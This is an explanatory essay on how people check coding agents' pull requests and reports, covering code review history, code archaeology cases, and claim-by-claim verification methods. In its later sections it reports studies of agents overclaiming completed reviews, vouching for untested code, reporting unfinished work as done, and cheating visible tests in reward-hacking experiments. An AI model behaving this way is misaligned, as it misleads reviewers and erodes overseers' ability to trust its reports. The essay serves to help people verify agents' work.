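# Human Review of AI Agents' Work in Software Engineering: What Must Be Checked and What Checking Costs

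## Code review and coding agents: what a reviewer is asked to approve

In code review, someone other than the author examines a proposed software change before it becomes part of the product. For most of the practice's history the author was a person, but since 2025 it has often been a coding agent, an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and repeats these steps until it judges the task done. An agent can explore an unfamiliar codebase (a product's full source code) and propose a change within hours, while an engineer new to the code might need weeks. Someone must still decide whether to believe the agent's report and whether to accept the change.

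### The path of a change

Suppose an online shop charges some customers twice for delivery. An engineer finds the lines of code responsible and edits them in a private copy. A version control system, which stores every past version of the code, compares this copy with the official one and produces a diff, a display of the lines added, removed or altered. The engineer then submits the change with a short description as a pull request, which is a proposal to make the change part of the official code.

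Automated tests then run. A test is a small program that gives the code a known input and compares the result with the expected one. For example, it might place an order for two books and confirm that the delivery charge appears once. Other programs look for formatting slips and common mistakes without running the code. *Modern Code Review* (Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues, 2018) reports that some of these checks at Google block a change when they fail, unless the developer explicitly overrides them.

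Next a colleague reads the diff and comments on particular lines. The author answers or revises, sometimes over several rounds, until the colleague approves. The change can then be merged into the official code. Release to customers may follow minutes or weeks later.

An approval can certify several things, which Google divides into three permissions. A fellow engineer confirms that the code does what its author says and that other people can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase agrees that the change belongs there, and an engineer with a company qualification in the programming language approves the style. In most reviews one person covers all three. The author may already hold the ownership and language permissions, but a colleague must always confirm that the code matches its description.

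### From inspection meetings to lightweight review

Code review began as a much more formal and time-consuming procedure. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how it was done at IBM. A normal team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, its coder and a tester. They each studied the material alone, then met for no more than two hours at a time because their ability to spot errors faded after that. At a design inspection, one of them, usually the coder, explained every branch of the logic while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error but left solving it until after the meeting, when the author made the repairs and the moderator confirmed every one. A single inspection of operating-system software took 90 to 100 person-hours.

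Fagan thought inspections were worth the effort because an error costs 10 to 100 times more to repair late in a project than early. In one of his cases, two programmers at the insurer Aetna wrote a business application of 4,439 statements. Inspections of the design and code caught 82 percent of the errors found by the end of six months' use, and testing caught the rest. The job took 46.5 programmer-days, including inspection meetings, compared with the 62 that the company's estimating software had predicted. The case covers only one small program, the time saved is measured against an estimate, and the error count leaves out any errors that nobody had yet found. The 82 percent figure is still a better measure than most later studies offer, because it takes into account the errors that inspectors missed.

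Few organisations kept up the meetings. When Bacchelli and Bird studied Microsoft in 2012 for *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, reviewers there worked in a shared tool when convenient, typing comments beside the relevant lines. Google's process was even lighter. Sadowski and colleagues analysed some nine million changes from 2014 to 2016 and found a median change of 24 lines, usually with one reviewer, and a median wait of under four hours for the whole process. Each week, the median developer wrote about three changes, reviewed four, and spent 2.6 hours reviewing. Most changes drew no comment beyond the approval itself, so silent approval, meaning a human approval with no written comment, was ordinary at Google well before agents wrote any code. It may be a perfectly good outcome for a clear 24-line change.

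What do organisations want from all this? Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, who argues that agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary for routine changes, names four goals that people on either side of that argument can accept:

- finding defects before they reach users;
- keeping the code to common standards, so that it stays readable and consistent;
- spreading knowledge, since author and reviewer learn from each other;
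- shared awareness, so that a team knows how its codebase is changing.

Programmers rank the purposes of review unequally. Of the 873 who answered Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44 percent ranked finding defects first and 39 percent ranked improving the code first, while fewer than one in ten put spreading knowledge or awareness first. The order at Google was different from the start. An early employee who helped introduce review there told Sadowski and colleagues that its main purpose was to force developers to write code that other developers could understand, and that catching bugs was welcome but secondary.

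### What reviewers catch

Bacchelli and Bird also classified 570 comments from Microsoft reviews. Programmers had ranked finding defects first among the goals of review, but only 78 of the comments, or 14 percent, concerned defects. Twice as many proposed improvements such as removing unused code or making a passage easier to read. Of the defect comments, 65 dealt with logic, mostly simple slips such as an unusual input that the author had overlooked. Only six concerned high-level matters, and five concerned security.

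Two years later Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, gave a similar figure from Microsoft's wider data: about 15 percent of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half concerned how easy the code would be to maintain. The title goes further than the numbers do. As Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* objects, the share of comments about defects is not a detection rate. A reviewer who finds every bug and also writes many remarks on style would score just as low. If each review held four comments, the blog argues, more than half of the reviews would contain one about a defect. (That is slightly generous. Four comments at 15 percent give an average of 0.6 defect comments per review, but if they fall at random only about 48 percent of reviews get one.)

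The objection's arithmetic is correct, but it leaves the main question open. What matters is recall, the share of real errors that a reviewer finds, and neither Microsoft study counted the errors that reviewers missed. The studies support a narrower conclusion, that the defects people report in ordinary review are few and mostly shallow, and that a team relying on review to expose deep design faults is taking a risk.

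The most likely reason is that understanding somebody else's change is hard. Reviewers told Bacchelli and Bird that this was their main difficulty, and 91 percent of the programmers in the survey said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review. They also rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding. Czerwonka and colleagues report that change authors at Microsoft judged only 33 percent of comments useful when the reviewer had never seen that part of the code, but about 67 percent by the third time the reviewer saw it. The rate of useful comments also fell noticeably once a change touched 20 files or more.

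### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a program that can carry out the model's requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two interact in Codex, OpenAI's agent. The program sends the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message to the user, which ends the agent's turn, or a request for an action, such as listing the files in a folder. The program performs the action, adds the output to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a single turn.

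Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what the agent typically does when told to fix failing tests. It runs the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The agent uses the result of each step to choose the next, much as an engineer would.

In the basic agent loop, the model that did the work also determines when the work is finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, a guide from the team behind Claude Code, states this and has the user check the result by hand. It also describes a variant in which a second model tests the result against a condition that the user sets in advance. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a long job the program replaces the earlier record with a summary, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may get lost. The agent's closing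 message on a long job may therefore be based on a summary of what happened.

### A change, an account and evidence

The agent gives the reviewer a change, an account of what it found and did, and evidence such as test results. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), Codex at its launch saved its edits, summarised them, and cited the terminal logs and test outputs behind the summary so that a user could trace its steps. OpenAI added that users still needed to review all agent-generated code by hand before integrating or running it.

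An agent asked to fix the double delivery charge from the earlier example might report that the basket page and the checkout page each add the charge, that it has removed the addition at checkout, that no other code depends on the removed lines, and that all tests pass. Verifying these claims means gathering evidence for them independently of the agent's word, and no single method can check all four.

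The diff shows whether the agent removed the lines, and an engineer who knows the checkout code can judge from it whether the remaining calculation is right. It doesn't show whether other code depended on those lines, because it includes only the changed lines and a little of their surroundings, and any dependent code would be in a file the agent didn't change. To find out, the reviewer has to search the rest of the codebase or ask somebody who knows it. The reviewer can confirm that the tests pass by rerunning them on a machine outside the agent's control, but also has to read them to see whether any of them places the kind of order that went wrong. If none does, the tests would have passed before the repair too.

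The change and the agent's account of it can be wrong independently. A sound change may come with a false explanation, which does no harm until another engineer relies on it. An agent may also diagnose the fault correctly but repair it badly, and still attach a genuine log of passing tests. When a user only asks Codex a question about the codebase, there is no diff, so the account is the only thing to review.

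### What human review took for granted

Review between colleagues relied on an author who understood the change. The reviewer could ask why a line was there, and the author, having weighed the alternatives, could usually answer. Bacchelli and Bird report that Microsoft's reviewers went to speak to the author in person in 20 to 40 percent of cases. Some of those reviewers complained that an author's description could be too thin, or could mention one thing when the change did many more, but they could still ask the author.

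An agent's pull request may contain a change that nobody has understood yet. Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that agents produce reasoning as they work, but that it usually disappears once the diff exists, so the reviewer has to reconstruct the purpose of the change from the code. Osmani suggests having the agent attach a log of what it was trying to do and which options it ruled out. The log would save the reviewer some reconstruction, but somebody would have to check it too.

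Code review used to keep pace without anyone planning for it because, as Osmani observes, a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. An agent can now write a thousand lines in less than a minute. At the rates Fagan recorded for operating-system code, inspecting that many lines took each member of a four-person team eight hours of preparation and nearly seven hours of meetings, or close to 60 hours in total. Inspections of business applications went four to six times faster, and modern reviewers are far less thorough, but no method lets people read code nearly as fast as an agent writes it. Review capacity, the number of changes a codebase's reviewers can examine properly in a given time, grows only when more people learn the code or each change takes less effort to check.

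The engineer who gave the agent its task may be the first person to read the result, and it is not settled whether that engineer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that agents' pull requests on GitHub appear to get either more or less independent review than people's do, depending on how that engineer is classified. A team using agents therefore has to work out what it must check in their output, how many hours of people's time that will take, and who should do it.

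## Code archaeology: finding out how existing code works and why

A reviewer judging an agent's repair often has to understand code that the repair doesn't change. Code archaeology means finding out how existing code behaves, and how and why it came to behave that way, from the code, its history and any related records. Debugging is narrower, because it starts from a known fault and can stop once the fault is gone, even if nobody learns what the original programmer intended. Documentation is a written account of the software, which an investigator may use as a clue or produce as a result. Code review has to end in a decision about a proposed change, whereas archaeology may begin before anyone has proposed one, for instance when a company wants to replace a system that none of its staff understand any more.

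To fix the online shop's double delivery charge, the agent removed the charge from the checkout page and kept the one on the basket page. Before approving the fix, a careful reviewer would want to use code archaeology to find out why the checkout page added its own charge.

### The steps of an investigation

An engineer begins by finding the code that produces the behaviour, usually by searching for something visible from outside, such as a phrase on the checkout page or the name of the database table that stores the charge. The engineer then traces the code's callers, which are the other parts of the program that use it, and follows the charge from where the program calculates it to the customer's bill. Suppose this turns up a screen where staff type telephone orders straight into the checkout.

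The history of the lines may explain the connection. Git, the most widely used version control system, has a "blame" command that shows who last edited each line of a file and in which commit (a saved set of changes). It doesn't show lines that have since been deleted or replaced, and the last edit may have been trivial. *AgenticSZZ* (2026) reports that blame led directly to 57.2 percent of the commits that introduced known bugs, while another 28 percent lay further back in the history. In the other 14.1 percent of cases, the repair had only added code, so there was no line to run the command on.

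Another way to find the commit is repeated halving. If the shop charged correctly in January and wrongly in June, the engineer tests a version from halfway between. If that version charges correctly, the fault arrived later; otherwise it was already present. Either result rules out half the versions, and the engineer repeats the test on the rest. Git's bisect command picks each version to test. Fourteen tests are enough for up to 2¹⁴, or 16,384, versions. Couder's *Fighting regressions with git bisect* gives an example from the Linux operating system in which 10,928 versions remained and the search needed roughly 14 steps. The engineer must be able to build and run the old versions, and the method can mislead if the behaviour changed more than once in the period.

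A commit often includes the number of a ticket, which records a fault report or a request. In the shop's case, an old ticket might contain a complaint that telephone orders, which skip the basket page, were going out with no delivery charge. The agent's repair would bring that fault back. *ACE*, a paper by Silva Moran, Brimijoin and colleagues on a code-exploring agent built at IBM Research, notes that developers often ask why code works as it does, and that the answer may be in tickets or separate documents rather than in the code.

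If the records don't answer a question, the engineer can still run the system and watch what it does, or ask somebody who was there. Running the system may reveal, for example, that a setting in the live shop switches the telephone screen off.

### Which steps agents shorten

Agents save the most time on searching, reading and summarising, but they can also take over some of the work of tracing a codebase's history. *LLM-Based Agents for Identifying Bug-Introducing Commits* (2026) describes an agent that looks for the commit that introduced a bug by doing a binary search through old versions of the source code with simple text-search tools. On four established datasets, it beat every earlier automatic method by at least nine percentage points of F1, a score that combines recall with the share of the tool's answers that are right.

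Agents are better at finding code than at explaining why it was written that way. In *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of questions about whole codebases, agents scored consistently well on questions about where something is, but markedly worse on questions about causes, trade-offs and the reasons behind a design. Stronger models have since overtaken the best performer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scores have probably risen. Part of the difficulty, however, comes from missing information, which a better model can't fix. If the shop threw away its old tickets when it changed software, no agent can read them. An agent without access to the live system has to guess which settings are active there, and if only a retired engineer remembers the telephone orders, someone has to call that engineer.

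A model that lacks the evidence may still produce an answer, and the answer may look no different from a well-founded one.

### Plausible findings that were wrong

*The Archaeologist's Copilot* (2026), an article on Martin Fowler's website, describes restoring a twenty-year-old library written in Java 1.5. The author began by asking a language model to read the code and help a newcomer get started. The model produced a tidy build file, the instructions for turning source code into a working program, but the build it described could not work. The file specified version 2 of a supporting library, while the code used version 1, which has entirely different commands. It was also written for a standard folder layout that the project did not have.

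The author then told the model to ignore the project's introductory file and audit the code, citing specific lines as evidence. The results were much better. The model dated the code to between 2005 and 2008 from its syntax and reported that the tests bypassed the networking code by using a stand-in that wrote to the local disk. The report was still incomplete, because at least one test did try to reach a server at an address the original developer had hard-coded.

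To find out what the code did, the author had to run it. This meant recreating a 2008 environment on an Intel machine, because the old version of Java would not run natively on a modern Apple laptop, and setting up a replacement server under the old address. The tests passed without any change to the code. The author noticed that the tests were running suspiciously fast only after moving to a newer build tool. The test program caught its own errors, printed a message and exited normally, so an automated build would have reported success even with no server. When the author removed the error handling, the build failed, and repairing the connection settings took an hour.

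The author did the checking, decided what the model could change and chose the environment, while the model converted files and cleared about fifty compiler warnings. The article advertises no product. The author discloses that AI helped draft it, and the draft seems to have needed another check, because the closing table lists Gradle 8 as the build tool even though the author explains earlier that Gradle 8 would not work with the chosen version of Java and that 7.6 was used instead.

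In *How I Audited 250K Lines of Legacy Code with 11 AI Agents*, a developer who writes as bchtitihi describes a ten-day audit of a Python system behind more than 900 websites. The first attempt, a single conversation with Claude, produced 1,100 paragraphs that looked impressive. Three days later the developer judged half of it wrong. The model had invented four database classes and said a library was absent when a simple search found it in 11 files. The developer then required a file and line number for every finding, which doesn't prevent an agent from misreading the lines it cites, and had agents review one another's work.

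Despite all of this, one error went unnoticed for several rounds. The agents reported 889 foreign keys, which are database rules requiring a value in one table to match a row in another, so that an order cannot refer to a customer who doesn't exist. They had counted the columns whose names began with "ref_". Fifteen new agents, without access to the earlier reports, repeated the search and also got 889. Then an agent queried the production database's list of rules and found 15 foreign keys, none of them on the tables that held business data. This overturned the migration plan, which had assumed there were 889 relationships to carry over. The published account still gives two different totals, 401 and 954, for the system's triggers (code that the database runs automatically), without explaining the difference.

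The same audit shows why people's memory matters. In seven of the eight critical modules, one developer had made 67 to 72 percent of the commits. An agent can find this in the commit history in minutes, but someone has to talk to the developer to learn what they know.

Palanisamy and Thiagarajan (2025), consultants at Thoughtworks, had far less to work with in *From Black Box to Blueprint*, also on Fowler's site. Their client's system had nearly 350 screens, more than 650 database tables and 1,200 stored procedures, which are programs kept inside the database. At its centre were 45 compiled files, which machines can read but people cannot, and no source code for them survived. When the consultants gave a model all the functions from these files at once, the input exceeded its context limit. When they gave it batches of hundreds, many of the summaries sounded alike, and cross-checking showed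 that the model had made them up. When they gave it one function at a time, they had no way to tell a right summary from a wrong one.

They made progress by starting from a clue they could verify. A table name in one compiled file led them to the function that used it, and they traced the calls upward from there, which narrowed more than 4,000 functions to about 40. They later accidentally told the model what they hoped to find. Its summaries began to match what they hoped for and misled them, so they had to start again with a clean record.

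Their rule was to confirm each finding from at least two independent sources, such as a screen and a stored procedure. They then walked users and system administrators through the resulting specification, a checkable statement of what the software should do. The main constraint was access to the live system. They could record only some of the database changes each screen caused, and they had no debugger to confirm where a process began. The experiment covered one thin slice of the system, from screen to database.

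### What agents leave out

Omissions are harder to find than false statements, which a checker can at least test. To notice an omission, the checker must know what should have been there, and nobody has a list of that for an undocumented system.

In *Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents*, Alves, Politowski and Montandon (2026) studied a business system for shopping malls that was more than twenty years old and written in Visual Basic 6, which Microsoft discontinued in 2008. Alves, who maintains the system, manually catalogued 160 rules and 171 database operations in 12 features totalling about 36,000 lines. Claude Code was then given the old code and rewrote each feature in a modern language without human help. Alves ran both versions, compared what they left in the database and looked for every catalogued rule in the new code. A second engineer independently judged the 160 rules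 and agreed with Alves on 149.

The agent reproduced 70 percent of the 331 items, including 92 percent for simple features and 47 percent for the two most complex. Of the 100 failures, six were faulty implementations and 94 were omissions, even though the agent had received the relevant code. It kept most rules that were gathered in one well-organised place but often lost those scattered among the events of on-screen forms. For example, the old purchasing feature e-mailed the people who had to approve a request and held the request for them. The new version sent no e-mail and created the request without waiting for approval.

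The 70 percent figure doesn't measure understanding alone, because the agent was rewriting the code as well as reading it. It is still the best evidence among these cases, because this is the only one in which somebody established the right answers first. Doing so took an engineer who already knew the system, and most companies that need code archaeology don't have one.

### Time before and after

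None of these investigators timed the same work with and without AI. The closest thing to a recorded baseline is in Thoughtworks' *Accelerating mainframe modernization with genAI*, which describes a car manufacturer trying to replace 15 million lines of COBOL, an old language for business software. The company had taken six weeks on average to work out what 10,000 lines did, with two full-time staff and an expert to review the result. With CodeConcise, a Thoughtworks tool that gives a language model a map of how the program's parts relate, it took about two weeks.

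The six-week figure is the client's own average, so it is better than a guess, but it measures elapsed time, not hours worked. The company estimated that the tool took a few hours to produce documents that used to occupy two people for more than four weeks. Most of the remaining two weeks must therefore have gone on something else, presumably people reading the documents, asking questions and waiting for experts, whose scarcity Thoughtworks had identified as the main bottleneck. The advertised saving of 60,000 person-days is a projection, equal to two people saving four weeks (40 person-days) on each of 1,500 modules of 10,000 lines. Before Thoughtworks arrived, the company had tried generative AI on its own, and its experts found the output only 60 percent accurate. Thoughtworks gives no comparable accuracy figure for CodeConcise.

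Agrawal, Das and colleagues (2026), who work for the IT services firm Cognizant, report a much larger saving in *From Code to Requirements*. Their seven cooperating agents recovered the business requirements of each undocumented service in under nine minutes, compared with 117 person-hours by hand. They call the 117 hours "a model, not a stopwatch measurement". The estimate assumes that people read 100 lines of code an hour, multiplies the reading time by 1.8 for a team with four roles and adds an allowance for analysis. The figures are also inconsistent, because the paper puts the manual total for 18 services at 34,981 hours, or more than 1,900 hours per service.

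Agrawal and colleagues' cost model allows one hour of human review per service. The agents extracted about 115 rules from each service, so a reviewer would have roughly half a minute per rule. The team also had a language model compare extracted rules with those that developers had cited in old defect records, and it found matches for more than a hundred. The matched rules are probably real, but the comparison doesn't show how many of the others are invented or how many rules the agents missed. The team acknowledges that its method largely misses stored procedures and behaviour determined only at run time. The method also treats tests as correct wherever sources conflict, which would have been a serious mistake with the Java library whose tests could not fail.

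| Case | Time before | Time with AI | Who checked | Commercial interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Archaeologist’s Copilot*: one Java library | Not given | Not given | The author, by running it | None apparent |
| bchtitihi: 250,000 lines of Python | 4–8 weeks for 2–3 consultants (estimate) | 10 days | Mostly other agents | Promotes own free method |
| Palanisamy and Thiagarajan: 350 screens, 45 compiled files | "Months" (no measurement) | "Weeks" (no measurement) | The consultants, users and administrators | Employer bid for the follow-on work and lost |
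| Thoughtworks: 15 million lines of COBOL | 6 weeks per 10,000 lines (client's average) | About 2 weeks | Not stated for the new tool | Sells the tool |
| Agrawal and colleagues: 18 services | 117 hours per service (model) | Under 9 minutes, plus 1 hour of review | Human reviewers, and a model using defect records | Employer sells IT services |
| Alves and colleagues: 12 features | Not measured | About 5 minutes per feature (measured) | The maintainer and a second engineer | None apparent |

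Agents and language models produce a first account of an old system far faster than people do. The cases are much weaker evidence for any particular speedup, because firms with services to sell reported the two largest savings, and neither figure is based on a controlled comparison.

### How much archaeology reviewers still do

Most pull requests are smaller than a system replacement, but their reviewers may still need to know about code that the diff doesn't show. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, looked for signs of this knowledge in 92,042 comments that people had left on agents' pull requests in 2,034 public codebases. A program picked out the names in each comment and checked whether they belonged to an existing file, function or other item that the pull request had not touched. For example, one reviewer's entire comment was "Use rootedParentOf util function", which referred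 to a helper in an unchanged file.

Such references appeared in 6.5 percent of the comments. When Farrag looked up the same names in unrelated codebases of similar size, only about 1 percent of comments matched, so coincidence explains little of the result. The odds of a reference rose by 35 percent for every tenfold increase in the number of code files. Most of that rise occurred below about 3,000 files, and the data are too imprecise to show whether it continues beyond that.

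In codebases that had both kinds of pull request, the share was 6.5 percent for agents' work and 4.3 percent for people's. The gap may come from the measuring program rather than from agents knowing less about the surrounding code, because the program found an estimated 59 percent of the true references in comments on agents' work and only 39 percent of those on people's. A rough correction for both missed and false matches brings the two shares to about 9 percent each. Farrag likewise found no robust evidence that references rise faster with codebase size for agents than for people. Developers also submit much agent work under their own names and may already have supplied some of the missing knowledge, which makes the comparison less clear.

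Reviewers of agents' changes therefore seem to draw on the rest of the codebase about as often as reviewers of people's changes do, at least in their written comments. The count leaves out any investigation that ends without a comment, such as when a reviewer spends twenty minutes looking for other uses of the checkout charge, finds none and approves the change.

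## The claims an agent makes and how each is checked

How hard a claim is to check depends mostly on what would disprove it. If an agent reports that a line of code came in with a certain commit, a reviewer can check by opening that commit. But to check a claim that nothing else in the company uses the line, the reviewer would have to look everywhere it could be used, because a single other use would disprove the claim.

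Suppose the company behind the online shop also runs shops for other retailers, and an engineer asks an agent to tidy the payment code. The agent finds a branch, meaning a piece of code that runs only under a certain condition, which rounds totals in Swiss francs to the nearest five centimes. It recommends deleting the branch, because a programmer added it for a client who has since left, nothing reaches it, and all tests pass. It cites the commit as evidence. This sounds like one finding, but it contains six claims:

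- an observation about the code, that the branch came in with the cited commit;
- a claim of intent, that the programmer wrote it for a particular client;
- an observation about the business, that the client has left;
- a universal claim, that nothing reaches the branch;
- a self-report, that all tests pass;
- a prediction, that deleting the branch will do no harm.

Agents also make causal claims, for example that a particular change caused the shop's double delivery charge. The estimates of checking effort below are rough and assume an engineer who already knows the system.

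| Kind of claim | Cheapest adequate check | Rough cost | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: "this line came in with that commit" | Open the commit and read it | A minute or two | Older versions of the same code under another name |
| Universal: "nothing else calls this" | Search code, settings and schedules, then record every use in the live system | An hour of work, then up to a year of waiting | Uses rarer than the period of recording |
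| Causal: "this change caused the fault" | Reproduce the fault, undo only that change, then restore it | An hour to several days | An older mistake that the change merely exposed |
| Intent: "the author wrote it for that client" | Find a record from the time, or ask somebody who was there | Minutes to days | Reasons nobody wrote down, and uses that came later |
| Prediction: "removal is safe" | Make the removal easy to reverse, and watch for a full business cycle | An hour of work, then the same wait | Harm that nobody notices or that nobody can undo |
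| Self-report: "all tests pass" | Rerun the tests on a clean copy and read what they cover | Machine time and perhaps half an hour | Behaviour that no test examines |

### A correct citation and a wrong conclusion

The reviewer opens the cited commit, which dates from 2019 and contains the rounding code, so the observation about the code is true. The commit message names a Swiss retailer and a ticket number, but it is weaker evidence of why the code exists because it is only the author's word. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of five active open-source projects in which about 44 percent of commit messages lacked sufficient detail, and another of more than 23,000 projects in which 14 percent were blank. It also describes a malicious 2018 commit to event-stream, a widely used JavaScript library. The message described a routine update, but the change added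 a component built to steal Bitcoin keys.

The ticket is better evidence because the person who wanted the change wrote it. In this ticket, the retailer explains that some customers pay cash on collection and that Switzerland has no coin smaller than five centimes, which supports the claim of intent. An e-mail to the accounts department confirms that the retailer's contract ended in 2023, which nobody could have learned from the code.

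The agent's citations are now all accurate, but its conclusion is still wrong. In 2021 a colleague preparing yearly settlements for a second Swiss client found the existing rounding code and used a settings file to make the settlement program call it. The lines of code did not change, so Git's blame command still leads to the 2019 commit and the reason given there. That commit explains why the programmer wrote the branch, but whether it is safe to delete depends on whether anyone has come to rely on it since, and the agent has offered no evidence about that. A reviewer who follows the citation will find what the agent described and may well approve the deletion.

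According to Maplecode's *Using AI Agents on Legacy Code* (2026), old business systems contain plenty of code like this. Maplecode, which sells modernisation work and gives no data, mentions a discount that a program applies in the wrong order because of one customer's 2009 contract, and a field that must stay filled because a regulator's export reads it. It advises against removing odd behaviour until a person can say why it existed, or until the team has openly decided to remove it and see what breaks. The rule is sensible, but it wouldn't have saved the Swiss settlements, because everyone involved could have correctly said why the branch existed.

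### Why a search finds nothing

An engineer can search the codebase for the name of the rounding function, for example round_to_five, in less than a minute. If the search finds only the function and its test, the function may still be in use, because a search by name can miss at least three kinds of caller.

The settings file that the colleague edited in 2021 contains only the word "five". When the settlement program runs, it joins "round_to_" to that word and calls the function with the resulting name, so the full name appears nowhere in the calling code. A timetable on a server starts the settlement program, and that timetable may not be in the codebase. An outside accounting system might also request rounded totals over the internet. That calling code would belong to another company, so no search of the shop's files could find it.

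Agents can quickly follow leads of the first sort if somebody points them at the right files. But Maplecode warns that in a large codebase an agent retrieves the parts that look relevant, while the odd behaviour that matters often depends on a setting in a part that doesn't. If that is right, agents will be most reliable on self-contained code and least reliable where systems connect, which is where a wrong deletion does the most damage.

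An agent can also fail to read what it was supposed to read. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9 percent of test runs. Depending on the model, 59 to 96 percent of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents were also more likely to miss defects planted by the researchers in the runs where they overclaimed in this way. A reviewer who is told "nothing reaches it" should therefore ask where the agent looked and compare the answer with the log of files it opened. A short program can do the comparison.

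One counterexample refutes a universal claim, so it makes sense to look first for one that is quick to find. The reviewer could query the shop's database for any invoice in francs dated after the retailer left. In this example the query finds last January's settlements, and the reviewer can reject the proposal after five minutes. If the query had found nothing, the claim would still be unproven, because the accounting system might request rounded totals without storing an invoice.

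The next step would be to add a line to the branch that writes to a log whenever the code runs. Unlike a search, this catches every kind of caller, because it records each run regardless of what triggered it. But it only covers the period of recording, so thirty days without a log entry in June are no evidence about a settlement that runs each January. The log has to span the longest business cycle, which here means at least a year, and even that would miss a recovery procedure that staff use only after a disaster. If the company deletes its logs after 90 days, the existing logs don't go back far enough, and it would have to start recording now and wait at least a year.

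### What an experiment can show about a cause

An agent might report that a June commit caused the double delivery charge, citing complaints that began that week. Timing alone is weak evidence, because the same release may have included other commits, and somebody may have changed a delivery setting on the same day. An engineer can check the claim better by reproducing the double charge on a test copy, undoing only the June commit, and placing the same order again. If the fault disappears, the engineer restores the commit to see whether the fault returns. This takes an hour when the fault is easy to reproduce, and much longer when it appears only under live traffic or when later changes build on the suspect commit.

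The diagnosis can be wrong even when the result is clean. The checkout page may have calculated its own charge for years while other code discarded the figure. If the June commit removed that code, undoing the commit removes the symptom but leaves the duplicated calculation in place. Git's bisect command has the same limitation because it finds the version in which the fault first showed, which may not be the version that introduced it.

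### What "all tests pass" covers

Rerunning the tests takes little effort and catches reports that are invented or out of date. Out-of-date reports do occur in practice. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared the builders' final reports with the record of what they had done. In four of six unsupported reports on newly created agents, the builder claimed that code worked or had passed verification when the code, or the relevant part of it, had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, vouched for a file that differed from every version it had run. In such a case, the log of passing tests may be genuine but come from a different version of the code.

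All nine unsupported reports on creating and optimising agents claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a reviewer short of time should check claims of success first.

Rerunning the tests won't help if the agent deletes the rounding branch along with the only test that used it, because the remaining tests will still pass. The reviewer has to check which tests the diff removes or edits, then run an order in francs through the code from before and after the change.

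*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes several cases in which the tests passed but the work was unfinished. One agent had to make sure that a database kept the same indexes, which speed up searches, whether a table was new, rebuilt or recovered. Two tests of the indexes passed and the agent announced that all tasks were complete, but for some tables its code stopped before the step that ensured the indexes. Another agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the work to the main codebase instead of the contributor's separate copy, which the pull request it was supposed to update drew on. Overstated success accounted for 235 of the unfaithful claims in the collection, or 69.3 percent. Because this percentage covers only false claims, it doesn't show how often agents' claims are false.

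Tests are an even weaker check when the agent knows that passing them is all that counts. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 percent cheated in the first round. The rate was 94 percent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent among those that saw an AI reviewer reject one. Agents may cheat far less often in ordinary work, but these results are a good reason to keep at least one test that the agent hasn't seen.

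### What makes a removal safe

A reviewer can't conclusively check a prediction in advance. They can only test the claims it rests on and limit the damage if it is wrong. For the rounding branch, that means leaving the code in place with an alarm that goes off whenever it runs, waiting a full year, and then deleting it in a separate commit that anybody can revert.

Git can bring back deleted code in minutes. It can't recall invoices that went out with the wrong totals, so the amount of checking should depend on what the company could undo outside the code. It should also depend on what the deletion is worth. If a dozen tidy lines cause nobody any trouble, a year of watching them costs more attention than they do, and the reasonable decision may be to leave them alone. (For larger jobs, the checking has to come out of the hours that the agent saved.)

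### How often descriptions fail to match the code

The best-known figure for how often agents misdescribe their work comes from *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, by Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026). They analysed 23,247 closed pull requests by five coding agents in public codebases and found that 406 (1.7 percent) had descriptions that matched the code poorly. The rate was 8.7 percent for GitHub Copilot, 4.5 percent for Cursor and below 1 percent for Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Devin.

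The researchers counted mismatches with a formula that gave 40 percent of the weight to whether the pull request changed the kinds of file its description mentioned, 30 percent to whether the description's length suited the size of the change, and 30 percent to whether its wording suited the type of task. In a sample of 600 that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the formula found 55 percent of the clear mismatches, and about a quarter of the pull requests it flagged were flagged wrongly. It counted partial mismatches as matches.

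The formula also doesn't measure whether an explanation is true. The description "Delete unused franc rounding" could score perfectly on a diff that deletes the franc rounding, even if that code was still in use. The 1.7 percent therefore estimates how often a description visibly doesn't fit its change, and the share of pull requests containing some false claim could be much higher.

In 432 partial or complete mismatches classified by hand, 45.4 percent of the descriptions claimed changes that the code didn't contain. Another 22 percent left out significant changes, and 18.8 percent consisted of generic or placeholder text.

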